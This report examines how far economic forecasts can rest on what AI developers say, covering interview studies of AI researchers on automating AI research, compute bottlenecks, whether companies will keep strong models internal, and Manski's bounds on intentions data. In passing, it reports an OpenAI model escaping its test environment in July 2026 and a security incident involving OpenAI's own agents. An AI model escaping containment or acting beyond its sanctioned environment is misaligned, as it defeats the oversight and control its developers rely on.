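# Interviewing AI developers to learn what they intend, and how far economic forecasts can rest on it

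## What it means to ask AI developers about the future

Economists, officials and investors can use several kinds of evidence to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs and output. One is testimony from AI developers, the people and companies that build AI systems. A researcher asks them what they are trying to build, when they expect to have it and how they plan to get there, then works out what the economy might look like if they succeed. Forecasters care most about answers from frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general systems.

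### Why a forecaster would ask

Most economic forecasting extrapolates from past data, which contain nothing about systems that nobody has built. A 2024 blog post, *Sci-fi economics*, uses the term "temporal validity" for the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which lets economists apply old results to new times. Its example is a well-known study of call-centre workers who received an early AI assistant. The workers became more productive, especially the less skilled ones. But by the time of the post, the best systems were already far better than the one in the study. The author thought full automation of customer service, which the study could not measure, was more likely than further help for the staff.

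Forecasters struggle to predict turning points even where AI plays no part. According to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, professional forecasters of US productivity had raised their expectations to 2.5% a year by 2004, just as a boom was ending and growth was falling to 1.3%. By 2023 they had lowered their expectations to 1.3%, when productivity growth may have been about to pick up again.

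Expert estimates of AI's economic effects barely overlap. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* compares a projection by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, that AI will raise US productivity by a total of 0.71% over ten years with scenarios by Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia in which the economy grows by as much as 18% a year. In a working paper that ProMarket summarised in July 2026, Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron attribute part of the spread to models that focus too narrowly on what AI can do now. That same month, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement urging their profession to study the economics of much more powerful AI. Korinek, one of the organisers, described the present state of knowledge as "driving in the fog" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'We are driving in the fog'*).

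Developers have two advantages when asked about the future. The first is that they choose what to build, and some of their choices directly affect work. According to the blog post *Economists, mobilize*, the major AI companies explicitly aim to build systems that can substitute flexibly for human cognitive labour. The second is that developers see their systems before anyone else does. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, the solution came from an internal model that the public could not use. Outsiders learn about such systems mostly when a company decides to tell them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the companies disclose their internal use of AI voluntarily and sporadically, and that each uses its own metrics. An interviewer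 can at least ask developers questions that their company has not chosen to answer publicly.

### The technical and economic terms

An AI model is a program that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during the learning stage, called training, the model processes very large amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections whenever the model makes mistakes. This takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute", meaning specialised chips and the software and buildings to run them. Every later use of the model also takes compute, so a company has to divide a limited supply between research and paying customers. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

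An agent is an AI system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. When a receipt is missing, a chatbot explains what to do, whereas an agent might search the company's email, write to the supplier and enter the receipt in the accounts. Frontier companies also hope that agents will take over much of the companies' own research, which is called automated AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists this among their aims and adds that there is little data on its consequences. If agents could do this research, every other system on a developer's list might arrive sooner.

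This report uses two economic measures throughout. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added by all industries, which is what they sell minus the energy, materials and services they buy. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics defines labour productivity in *Office of Productivity and Technology* as real output divided by hours worked. According to the bureau's *Productivity* page, output of US nonfarm businesses rose 3.7% in the third quarter of 2026 and hours rose 0.1%, so output per hour rose 3.6%. The bureau also publishes total factor productivity, which compares output with capital and other inputs as well as labour. These measures can move differently. If an agent did the work of a thousand bookkeepers and they found no other work, output per hour would rise while GDP might hardly change. If the agent also needed an expensive new data centre, some of the gain in output per hour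 would come from the extra capital, so total factor productivity would rise by less than output per hour.

### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose somebody at an AI company tells an interviewer, "We are building an agent that will do a bookkeeper's job by the end of next year." This example is invented, but developers often talk this way. A listener could interpret the statement in at least five ways, and different evidence would disprove each one. Recording it as a single data point (bookkeeping, automated, next year) would hide these differences.

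A developer's answer about the future may describe what the company is trying to achieve. Any date it gives is then a target, and managers sometimes set targets that they expect to miss. An agent that arrives two years late does not show that the company misstated its aim. Internal documents would show this if they revealed that the company was really after something else, such as a tool to sell to bookkeepers.

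When a developer says they will build an accounting agent by a certain date, the statement may describe a plan with resources behind it, such as a team, a budget, compute, and real accounting records to train on. An interviewer can check for these long before that date. If two people are working on the agent in their spare time, or the budget covers only a prototype, there is no such plan, however sincerely the developer wants the product.

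Taken as a prediction, the sentence is about what the speaker thinks will happen, whoever makes it happen. The word "will" doesn't indicate a probability, so the interviewer has to ask for one. A missed deadline counts heavily against someone who was 95% sure and hardly at all against someone who would have said one chance in three. The interviewer also has to settle a test in advance, or both sides can claim afterwards to have been right. One such test is whether the agent closes the monthly books of fifty small firms with no more corrections than a human bookkeeper needs.

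"We are building" is also a self-report, about the speaker's present work. The speaker may mean that a prototype already reconciles most of the company's own accounts, which usage logs or a timed trial could refute today. Vendors already make claims of this kind about their own products. *Pilot touts Meridian, says AI comparable to seasoned accountant* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the accounting company Pilot announced Meridian, a product it presented as performing the full scope of bookkeeping and financial reporting. The agent platform Arc, described in *Accrual launches Arc AI agent platform for accountants* (Bacudo, 2026), works under closer supervision. An accountant sets an objective, and the software proposes a plan and seeks approval before it returns the completed work. Software used this way can do a large share of a bookkeeper's tasks while a person remains responsible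 for the books. Whether that counts as doing "a bookkeeper's job" depends on what the speaker meant by the phrase, so the interviewer needs to ask.

Finally, the sentence may be a claim about economic effects, namely that businesses will pay for the agent and employ fewer bookkeepers. This can be false even if the agent works perfectly. Owners may not trust it, a lender may insist on a human signature, or the agent may cost more than it saves. The evidence would be figures for bookkeepers' employment, hours and pay. Lichtenberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, has found the same gap in measures of how "exposed" jobs are to AI. Measures of what AI could do in theory are systematically higher than measures of what workers use it for, because the theoretical ones leave out whether anyone has adopted the technology or would find it worth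 the cost. The measures differ most for jobs such as telemarketer, writer and tax preparer, the last of which is similar to bookkeeping. The date in the invented sentence also applies only to the agent, so there is no date for the change in hiring.

OpenAI has expressed one target in most of these forms within a year. In October 2025 Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in a livestream that "we think it is plausible" that the company would have an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026. Engadget quoted this prediction in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written recap, Altman called it a goal that "we may totally fail at". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported the aim together with the spending meant to support it, in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In June 2026,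 *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. The same paragraph stated an "internal belief" that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. Another of the three goals was to "accelerate the economy".

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that the company had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind the company's metrics, one of which was 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Three weeks later, Altman told an audience of software developers, "We now have an AI research intern"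 (Constantin, *'We now have an AI research intern'*, 2026). A forecaster who recorded only Altman's statement would have missed the definition, the warning and the fact that OpenAI had assessed itself.

### Where the statement comes from and who makes it

Confidential research interviews are the best source for sorting out these meanings, because the interviewer can ask what the speaker meant. They are usually semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer follows a fixed list of topics but can ask follow-up questions. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for example, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) kept their 25 participants anonymous and let them review their quotations before publication. Anonymity makes it easier for participants to speak candidly, but it also prevents readers from looking up a speaker's earlier forecasts or holding the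 speaker to this one two years later.

Everyone in a staff survey answers the same questions, which gives researchers numbers they can compare across groups. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers of employees of AI companies, academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. But researchers can't ask follow-up questions in a survey, so if one respondent takes "do a bookkeeper's job" to mean the tasks and another takes it to mean the whole position, their answers are averaged together.

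Public interviews with executives have names and dates attached, so anyone can check them later. But investors, customers, regulators and possible recruits are also listening. Speeches and company blog posts have the same audiences, and a post may have no individual author. On one September weekend, OpenAI published a research post under the company's name and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, under his own. Kahn (2026) recounted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company reported "strong progress" toward an automated researcher, while Pachocki wrote that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace. Quoting either as "OpenAI's view" would mislead.

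The speaker's job matters as much as the setting. An engineer knows which accounts the prototype got wrong this morning but may not know whether the company will sell it. A research leader knows which projects are getting compute. Chief executives decide on budgets and releases and raise the money, so they have the most power to make the bookkeeping sentence come true and the most reason to say it early. Depending on the speaker, "we" can mean a team of six or a company of thousands. Former employees no longer have a manager to please, though some still hold shares or have joined a competitor. What they know also goes out of date quickly, because a model can be obsolete within a year. Field and colleagues listed their four former frontier researchers separately from the seven current ones, so readers can see where the two groups differ.

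### Four questions for any forecast built on interviews

To get from a developer's sentence to a forecast about the economy, a researcher has to answer four questions in order.

One question is whether the statement is sincere, meaning that the company is really pursuing the stated aim or that the speaker really believes the prediction. Some of the more sceptical people Field and colleagues interviewed thought that frontier companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. What an insincere speaker says may still turn out to be right, but the interview gives the forecaster no reason to expect it.

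The reliability of an answer depends partly on whether the speaker is in a position to know. An honest engineer may describe a prototype accurately but know little about next year's budget. Nobody is well placed to predict the date of a research breakthrough, because it depends on experiments that no one has run.

A system that developers intend to build may never be released, either because the work fails or because the company keeps the result to itself. Of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only a fifth expected public release. Secrecy is less of a worry for a bookkeeping agent, which is worth more to its maker if it is sold, but its release could still be delayed. OpenAI reported that in the summer of 2026, after a security incident with its own agents, it paused one stage of training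 for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Developers interviewed that spring could not have included this pause in a schedule.

Developers have the smallest advantage in predicting what the economy will do with an AI system. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds no models with validated parameters for predicting how technical capability will change society. It calls computer scientists "ill-equipped to predict economic diffusion", the spread of a technology through firms and households. According to the review, it is difficult even to use how well an AI system writes code to predict how much more a programmer will get done. For the bookkeeping agent, the people to ask are the small businesses and accounting firms that would have to buy it.

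## How the interviews are done and what they have found

Economists have long disagreed about whether they can learn anything about the economy from interviews. The best-known objection is in Milton Friedman's *Essays in Positive Economics* (1953). Critics of standard theory were complaining that firms do not weigh extra costs against extra revenue as the theory assumes, and much of their evidence came from businessmen's answers to questions about their decisions. Friedman thought this evidence was irrelevant, because a theory of firms has to predict what firms do, and it can do that even if no manager recognises the reasoning in it. He compared the critics' method to testing theories of longevity by asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. An 85-year-old may sincerely credit a daily walk, but only a comparison with people who did not walk would show whether it helped.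 In a footnote, Friedman allowed that such questions could be "extremely valuable in suggesting leads" for new hypotheses, but he considered them almost entirely useless for testing hypotheses.

During the recession of the early 1990s, Truman Bewley, an economist at Yale, wanted to know why wages do not fall when many people are looking for work, as the price of lettuce or fish would fall in a glut. Economists had many theories, and he did not know which to believe. *A Depressed Labor Market as Explained by Participants* (Bewley 1995) reported on 334 interviews with company managers, labour leaders, recruiters and counsellors of the unemployed, most of them in Connecticut. Bewley chose interviews because payroll data record what firms pay but not why. Watching the daily life of many firms for a long time might also reveal the reasons, but he thought this impractical, so he asked the people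 who made the decisions.

The employers' main answer was that pay cuts hurt morale. They said workers take a pay cut as an insult and stay resentful, whereas people who lose their jobs take their unhappiness with them. According to Howitt's *Looking Inside the Labor Market* (2002), Bewley paid little attention to morale at first and changed his questions as managers kept bringing it up.

Howitt shared some of Friedman's distrust of what people report about their own thoughts, but he accepted these reports because so many employers agreed and because surveys in Britain, Sweden and the United States had produced similar answers. Payroll records fit too. One large US firm had fewer than 200 pay cuts in more than 50,000 observations. But any theory of why wages rarely fall predicts this, so the records do little to show that morale is the reason. Howitt reports that of the 55 employers who had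 tried cutting pay, 51% described serious morale problems. Bewley's own 1995 summary was milder. He thought the effects had not been very bad in most cases, perhaps because firms cut pay only where they expected to succeed, and that employers might be exaggerating the danger. So an employer can correctly report why she avoids pay cuts but misjudge what a cut would do. Likewise, an AI researcher's beliefs may explain what a company is building without being a good guide to the results.

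Interviews are good at uncovering reasons, mechanisms and possibilities that the interviewer had not suspected. Bewley (2007), in *Insights Gained from Conversations with Labor Market Decision Makers*, wrote that he was "looking for hypotheses". One he found was that employers with good permanent jobs turned away applicants who had earned 20% to 30% more in their last job, because they feared these applicants would soon leave. This helps to explain why unemployed people could not simply offer to work for less, and he knew of nobody who had documented it in detail. Piore (2004), in *Qualitative Research*, describes how he and a colleague went to Italy to study underground labour markets and instead found small firms using advanced technology. Their clue to the firms' origins, which no questionnaire would have recorded, was the pride of the elderly founders who showed them around while their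 children ran the business.

Interviews of this kind cannot show how common a view or behavior is. Bewley picked people who were well informed and articulate, often through personal contacts, and warned that his data could not give unbiased estimates of how many firms behaved in a given way. If 11 of 25 AI researchers interviewed mention a shortage of computing power, it does not follow that 44% of all AI researchers are worried about it.

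*The Rejection of Qualitative Research Methods in Economics* (Lenger, 2019) found that economists still seldom publish qualitative research. But there is now a literature that uses people's open-ended answers to study their motives. *Understanding Economic Behavior Using Open-ended Survey Data* (Haaland, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reviews it, including interviews conducted by AI.

Interviews with AI developers are harder to check than Bewley's. The employers he interviewed explained decisions they had already made, about wages that other researchers could measure. AI developers often talk about systems that have not been built, so researchers cannot yet make the comparison with actual behaviour that Friedman wanted.

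### From the first invitation to the published quotation

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed AI researchers about automated AI research, and they documented their procedure in unusual detail. They invited 182 people, and 25 accepted, or about one in seven. The interviewers found seven of the 25 by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" (AI that improves its own abilities), eight through workshops at two large machine-learning conferences, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations. They also asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which makes it less likely that the participants all belong to one circle of friends.

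Nobody knows what the other 157 think. People who find automated research exciting or alarming may have been more willing to spend an hour discussing it, and people at secretive companies less willing. Bewley had the same difficulty. So few strangers agreed to talk that random sampling was impractical, and he arranged about two-thirds of his interviews through personal contacts or intermediaries.

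Field and colleagues' question guide had 14 core questions in three groups, about what automated research would look like, what organisations would do with it, and what risks and rules it might bring. Each question had follow-ups to use if an answer was thin. They also gave participants definitions of the main terms. Their definition of an AI system for automating research covered anything that contributes meaningfully to developing frontier models. They kept it broad to avoid leading people, but this meant one participant could answer with a good coding assistant in mind and another with a system that replaces the whole research staff.

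The order of questions can also influence answers. Participants heard about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research carries AI far beyond human ability within a year. Those who had not read it got a summary. Two questions later, the interviewer asked participants whether they expected an "intelligence explosion". Hearing about the scenario first may have made rapid change seem more plausible.

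Much depends on the follow-up questions. Widner (2022), in *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, draws on a decade of interviews with public officials. She argues that skilled interviewers arrive with several rival explanations and ask about each. They find out how the speaker knows something, such as whether he attended a meeting or heard about it from a colleague, and weigh the account accordingly. They give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests. They also ask for observable details when a claim is vague. If an official says that rival factions learned to work together, the interviewer can ask how long it took to arrange a meeting between them. Similarly, an interviewer who hears that AI has sped up research can ask which project finished early and by how many weeks.

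Field began each interview by reading out a consent script, which said that participants could skip any question, could withdraw within 48 hours, and spoke for themselves rather than for their employers. Each interview took 40 to 60 minutes, and speech-recognition software transcribed the recording. The team then replaced names with pseudonyms and specific employers with general labels, such as "Frontier AI Company". The script promised that the team would delete the recordings after transcription and the transcripts at the end of the project. Deleting them protects people who talk about their employers, but it also prevents anyone else from checking the conclusions against the transcripts. Bewley was more cautious and took notes by hand, because he thought a recorder might frighten people and he did not want a record of any illegal activity they mentioned.

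Field then coded the transcripts, which means he labelled each idea that came up repeatedly, such as "limited compute", and grouped related labels into themes. He did this alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reader would have made the same choices. For the questions on which the paper sorts participants into camps, the team used Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. They gave Claude one anonymised transcript at a time, with instructions to classify the person's position and list the supporting quotations. An AI model can apply the same instructions to every transcript, however many there are, but it can also misread a hedged answer.

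Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. In one passage, all but one participant accept that AI could come to improve itself autonomously, but in another, two participants dismiss the idea. A count of codes also shows only how many transcripts mention a subject. When 11 transcripts mention compute, the other 14 participants did not necessarily think it was plentiful, since their conversations may never have reached the subject. Howitt noticed the same problem in Bewley's tables.

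When participants reviewed their quotations, they could correct mistakes or remove details that might identify them, and also tone down a remark they regretted.

### Which research tasks AI might take over first

David Owen of the research institute Epoch AI asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities about their daily work. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) found that their work ran in a cycle of forming a hypothesis, running experiments and studying the results. Coming up with ideas was vital but took much less time than writing and debugging code, even for senior people who also managed others.

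All eight therefore expected engineering to account for most of whatever automation came in the next five years, but they disagreed about how much automation there would be. Two thought agents would write the code and run the experiments from a plain-language description, which might automate half or more of their current work. Two others expected only better coding assistants, and one of them called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The remaining four expected useful help but little full automation. Most participants stressed that they had low confidence in these predictions.

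Owen also showed the participants sample tasks from tests that other researchers were developing. One task was to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient variant, retrain the model and measure the result. Another was to find an error in a program that runs on graphics chips. Six of the eight thought that an AI system able to solve such tasks alone would automate work that takes up a substantial share of researchers' hours, perhaps half. One had spent at least a month on variants of the component in the first task. A more sceptical participant said the same ability would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

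Six of the eight also doubted that AI would reach this level soon. Two years later, OpenAI described its automated research intern in much the same terms that the two optimists had used.

The participants' reasons for doubt are more useful to a forecaster than the split in their predictions. They named weaknesses in reliability, open-ended planning, deep reasoning, novelty and the use of long documents. On reliability, one participant explained that when an agent tries out a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, and may have to repeat the work to find out. An accountant would have the same difficulty with an agent that reported a discrepancy in the books. A test score would not reflect this extra work, because the person marking the test already knows the right answer.

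Epoch AI has since listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. The ratings are its own staff's judgement, but repeating them would show which tasks change first.

### Why 900 times the labour would not give 900 times the speed

In March 2024, Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to suppose that full automation had already happened. They published the results in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In their scenario, 30 digital copies replace each employee, and each copy has the same skills but works 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. The scenario includes extra computing power to run the copies, but compute for experiments and training grows only at its recent rate.

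Most of the five thought this compute would become the main constraint. Researchers have to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works, and that takes time. One researcher said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so having more people think up experiments would lengthen the queue.

For example, staff on a ten-month project might spend five months thinking and coding and five months waiting for experiments. If 900 times the labour cut the thinking and coding to a few hours, the project would still take five months, only twice as fast as before. A tenfold speed-up would also require cutting the waiting to about one month.

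The researchers thought the copies could get more out of the same chips by stopping unpromising runs early, catching subtle bugs, choosing experiments better and testing ideas on small models, which take far less computing power to train. But some techniques work only at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which improves large language models but might not have improved the earliest, smallest ones. The five disagreed about how much the copies would gain in these ways. One thought that good researchers already choose their experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies might pick more of those.

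Each researcher compared how long a given amount of progress would normally take with how long it would take in the scenario. The speed-ups in the last column follow from their answers.

| Researcher | Speed-up of one of their own past projects | Overall progress in the scenario | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 |
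| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' progress in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' progress in under 4 months; 10 in 3 or 4 years | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarises these answers as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. The top of that range comes from researcher 3 alone, and one of researcher 1's answers falls slightly below the bottom. The researchers also disagreed about how the speed-up would change over time, which the range doesn't show. Researcher 4 expected a burst of progress that then slows down, whereas researchers 1 and 5 expected the speed-up to grow over longer periods. A model of economic growth would give very different results depending on which of these expectations it used.

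The scenario partly determined the answer about compute, because multiplying labour by 900 while experimental compute grows only as before is bound to make compute look scarce. Several of the researchers objected that the copies would work on the shortage, and might design better chips or earn money to buy more of them. The interviews don't cover when full automation might come, because the scenario assumed it. Leibowich and his colleagues found all five interviewees through their own contacts, and thought the interviewees' views best represented researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

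Compute came up again in the later interviews by Field and colleagues. It was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 of 25 transcripts, while data came up in five. Some of the participants who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that more building would solve, and others saw it as a physical limit on explosive growth. The repeated mention of compute gives some support to the mechanism, although the studies drew on people from neighbouring circles, whose opinions may not be independent.

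### The expected path from coding tool to autonomous researcher

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Seven were research scientists at frontier companies, and four had previously held such jobs. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. Two worked at other large technology companies, one had founded a startup, and two worked for nonprofits. As research scientists, the current and former frontier staff knew the technical work at first hand but did not necessarily have a say in budgets or releases.

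Seventeen of the 25 participants described much the same path. At first, AI tools speed up programming while people check the results. One frontier researcher looked forward to a coding assistant that would make them five times as fast. Next, AI handles whole parts of a research project while people set the direction. Finally, AI runs complete research cycles by itself. One professor predicted that humans would then be the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them. The participants' predictions diverged beyond this point.

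Some later evidence bears on the first stage. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, cites Anthropic's report that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools. Anthropic added that this probably does not make them eight times as productive.

Field also gives reasons to expect AI research to advance faster than other work. A computer can check automatically whether code runs, which gives AI systems plenty to learn from, and the companies are deliberately targeting this work. If he is right, forecasters should not assume that jobs without such a check will follow at the same pace.

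Of the 21 participants who gave a definite view, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, including most of the frontier researchers. Academics were more divided, and several thought that conceptual breakthroughs were still missing. Participants attributed the gap to several causes, including who chooses to join the companies and what each side has an incentive to say. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one frontier researcher expected gradual change and rejected the idea that self-improvement would suddenly begin one day.

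Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate. Owen's interviewees had made a similar distinction a year earlier. A PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which is which. AI models learn what is typical in their data, so they may be worst at recognising the exceptional ideas. Two participants thought that AI could already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part was rejecting the bad ones. A frontier researcher thought that once a model could judge its own answers, the shortage of human time would stop holding back progress.

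### Whether companies will keep their strongest models to themselves

Companies might never sell an AI system that does research well. Field and colleagues asked about this directly, and the arguments on both sides were mostly economic. Competitive advantage comes up in twelve transcripts, since a company that sells such a system also helps its rivals catch up. Limited compute comes up in ten. A former frontier researcher estimated that $100,000 of compute might do work that would cost $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a company could lose money by renting its chips to customers instead of using them for its own research. Field uses the term "incentive flip" for the point at which a system becomes worth more inside the company than on the market.

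On the other side, participants in ten transcripts mention the need for money. The startup founder thought people overrate the chance of secrecy, because the labs have to raise another $20 billion a year and show investors that revenue is growing. A frontier researcher pointed out that AI companies know very little about other industries and would gain more by selling to firms that do. Some participants expected a compromise called distillation, in which a company trains a smaller, cheaper model to imitate its best one, then sells the copy and keeps the original.

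In the abstract, Field and colleagues write that 17 of 25 participants expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at companies or governments. The main text, however, counts only the 20 who clearly addressed the question. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company.

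The two figures differ in whom they include and what they count. The abstract's figure covers everyone interviewed, includes governments, and describes a growing tendency, which someone who expects partial release could also accept. The main text sorts people by what they think companies will do with one kind of model. The paper does not explain how to get from one figure to the other. Adding the six mixed answers to the ten gives 16, one fewer than the abstract's figure. Ten is therefore the safer number for the claim that companies will hold these models back. Even if the 20 had been a random sample, half of them holding this view would be compatible with anywhere from about 30% to 70% of all such researchers holding it.

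Field offers some precedents. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026, and an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment in July 2026 was for internal use only. But after a six-month delay, the rest of the economy gets the same system a little later, whereas if a company keeps the system for good, other firms would benefit only through weaker copies or through whatever the company chose to do with it. None of the published counts separates these cases, but an interviewer could by asking how long the company would wait before releasing a system.

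Secrecy would also leave forecasters even more dependent on the information companies volunteer. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, already calls that information "patchy".

### Milestones since the interviews

Field and colleagues asked participants what evidence would change their minds, and 22 of the 25 transcripts contain an answer. Coding ability came up most often. One professor proposed a model that could write 10,000 lines of code without an error. A nonprofit researcher suggested an AI system that trains a modestly sized model of seven billion parameters with very little human help, and also a tenfold increase in AI researchers' productivity.

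In August 2026, Field wrote that some of these milestones had been passed since the interviews, and he gave three examples. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The company Sakana had released an "AI Scientist" whose papers passed peer review at workshops. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had built a system in which an agent changes a model's code, trains the model, keeps or discards the change, and starts again.

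The first example does not belong on the list because participants already knew about the Olympiad results when they made their predictions. A frontier researcher had cited the "recent" results during the interviews. Karpathy's system is closer to the training run that the nonprofit researcher had in mind, although Field does not say how large its models are. Field names no system that met the milestone of a tenfold gain in productivity, which bears most directly on the economy.

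Two participants made predictions that can be checked by a given date. A PhD student expected AI systems to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or two years. The frontier researcher who cited the Olympiad reasoned from time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons for software tasks were then between one and two hours, and the researcher assumed that they would double every four months. Five doublings would bring them to about 40 hours, a full working week, in the spring of 2027.

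## What a stated intention can tell a forecaster

Suppose an interviewer asks a developer whether the company will be selling an accounting agent by the end of next year, and the developer says yes. Even if the developer is completely honest and judges the odds as well as anyone could, the forecaster can't tell from a one-word answer how sure the developer is.

Researchers disagreed about whether stated intentions could predict behavior long before anyone asked AI companies about theirs. In the 1980s most economists ignored stated intentions because people so often did something else, while demographers used women's stated intentions to predict births. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, Manski (1989, published 1990) argued that neither group had good grounds for its practice, and worked out how much a stated intention could reveal in the best possible case.

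### The most that a yes or no can reveal

Manski imagines an ideal respondent who knows everything she could know about her own situation on the day of the survey, and the true odds of whatever might still happen to her, such as a job offer or an illness. Asked whether she will do something, she gives the answer that is more likely to turn out right, so she says yes if her chance of doing it is above one half and no if it is below. A yes therefore places the probability somewhere between 1/2 and 1, whether she is 51% sure or 99% sure, and a no places it between 0 and 1/2.

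The same reasoning gives limits for a whole group. Let p be the share of people who say yes. Each of them has a chance of acting of at least 1/2 and at most 1, and each of the others has a chance of at least 0 and at most 1/2. The lowest share of the group that could be expected to act is

p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 0 = p/2

and the highest is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 1/2 = (1 + p)/2.

If 60% say yes, the share who act should lie between 30% and 80%. These limits are 50 percentage points apart whatever share says yes, and interviewing more people does not narrow the gap.

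Manski's simplest example shows how much answers and behaviour can differ. If everyone in a group has a 51% chance of acting, all of them say yes and about half of them act. A researcher who took the answers at face value would conclude that half the group had wrongly predicted what they would do, though nobody had made a mistake. If everyone's chance fell to 49%, all of them would say no, but the share who acted would hardly change. Conversely, a group whose confidence rises from 55% to 95% keeps saying yes, so a forecaster who repeats a yes-or-no question every year could miss a large change in what developers expect.

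Researchers have treated ordinary gaps between intentions and outcomes as errors. In a US survey from 1970, 40.5% of women intended to have more children, and 34% had more in the next five years. The demographers who compared the figures suggested that the women had overestimated because they failed to foresee how bad the times would be for raising children. By Manski's formula, the share who had more children could have been anywhere from about 20% to 70% even if the women had known their odds perfectly, so the gap needs no special explanation.

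Even these wide limits assume that interviewees consider a wrong yes exactly as bad as a wrong no, which may not be true. A developer who fears missing a promise may say yes only when 90% sure, while a founder who fears looking unambitious may say yes when only 20% sure. Unless the interviewer knows how sure each speaker must be to say yes, the answer does not even establish that the speaker thinks success is more likely than failure.

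### How well people predicted their own year

Manski compared the limits with what people did, using a survey of Americans in their last year of high school in 1972. In autumn 1973, interviewers asked them whether they expected to be working, studying, serving in the armed forces or keeping house in October 1974. A year later, interviewers asked what they had been doing. The results for men were as follows.

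| Activity in October 1974 | Did it, among men who had expected to | Did it, among men who had not expected to | Within Manski's limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 80% | 42% | Yes |
| Academic study | 67% | 6% | Yes |
| Military service | 67% | 1.2% | Yes |
| Vocational study | 16% | 3% | No |
| Homemaking | 9% | 0.4% | No |

If the men had been ideal respondents, at least half of those who expected vocational study would have taken it up. Only 16% of the 1,929 men who expected it did, and that group is too large for chance to explain the gap. The two sets of questions did not match perfectly. For example, the later set asked about the first week of October, so a man whose course began in the middle of the month would count as having dropped his plan. Manski deliberately offered no explanation and called for research into how people answer such questions.

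The answers about vocational study were still informative, though in a weaker sense. Men who expected to do it were about five times as likely to do so as men who did not expect to. A forecaster could have used the answers to rank the men well by how likely they were to study, but would have been badly wrong to read them as probabilities.

The women in the 1970 survey were much better at predicting whether they would have another child than when. Of those who intended to have more children, 66% had one within five years, compared with 12% of those who intended to have no more. Interviewers also asked the first group whether they intended to have their next child within two years. Of those who said yes, 41% had a child in that time, as did 29% of those who said no. The 41% is below Manski's lower limit of one half. The gap between yes and no was only 12 percentage points for the question about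 timing, compared with 54 for the question about having another child at all. AI developers often attach dates to their aims, as OpenAI did with its research intern, and a forecaster may have good reason to trust the aim more than the date.

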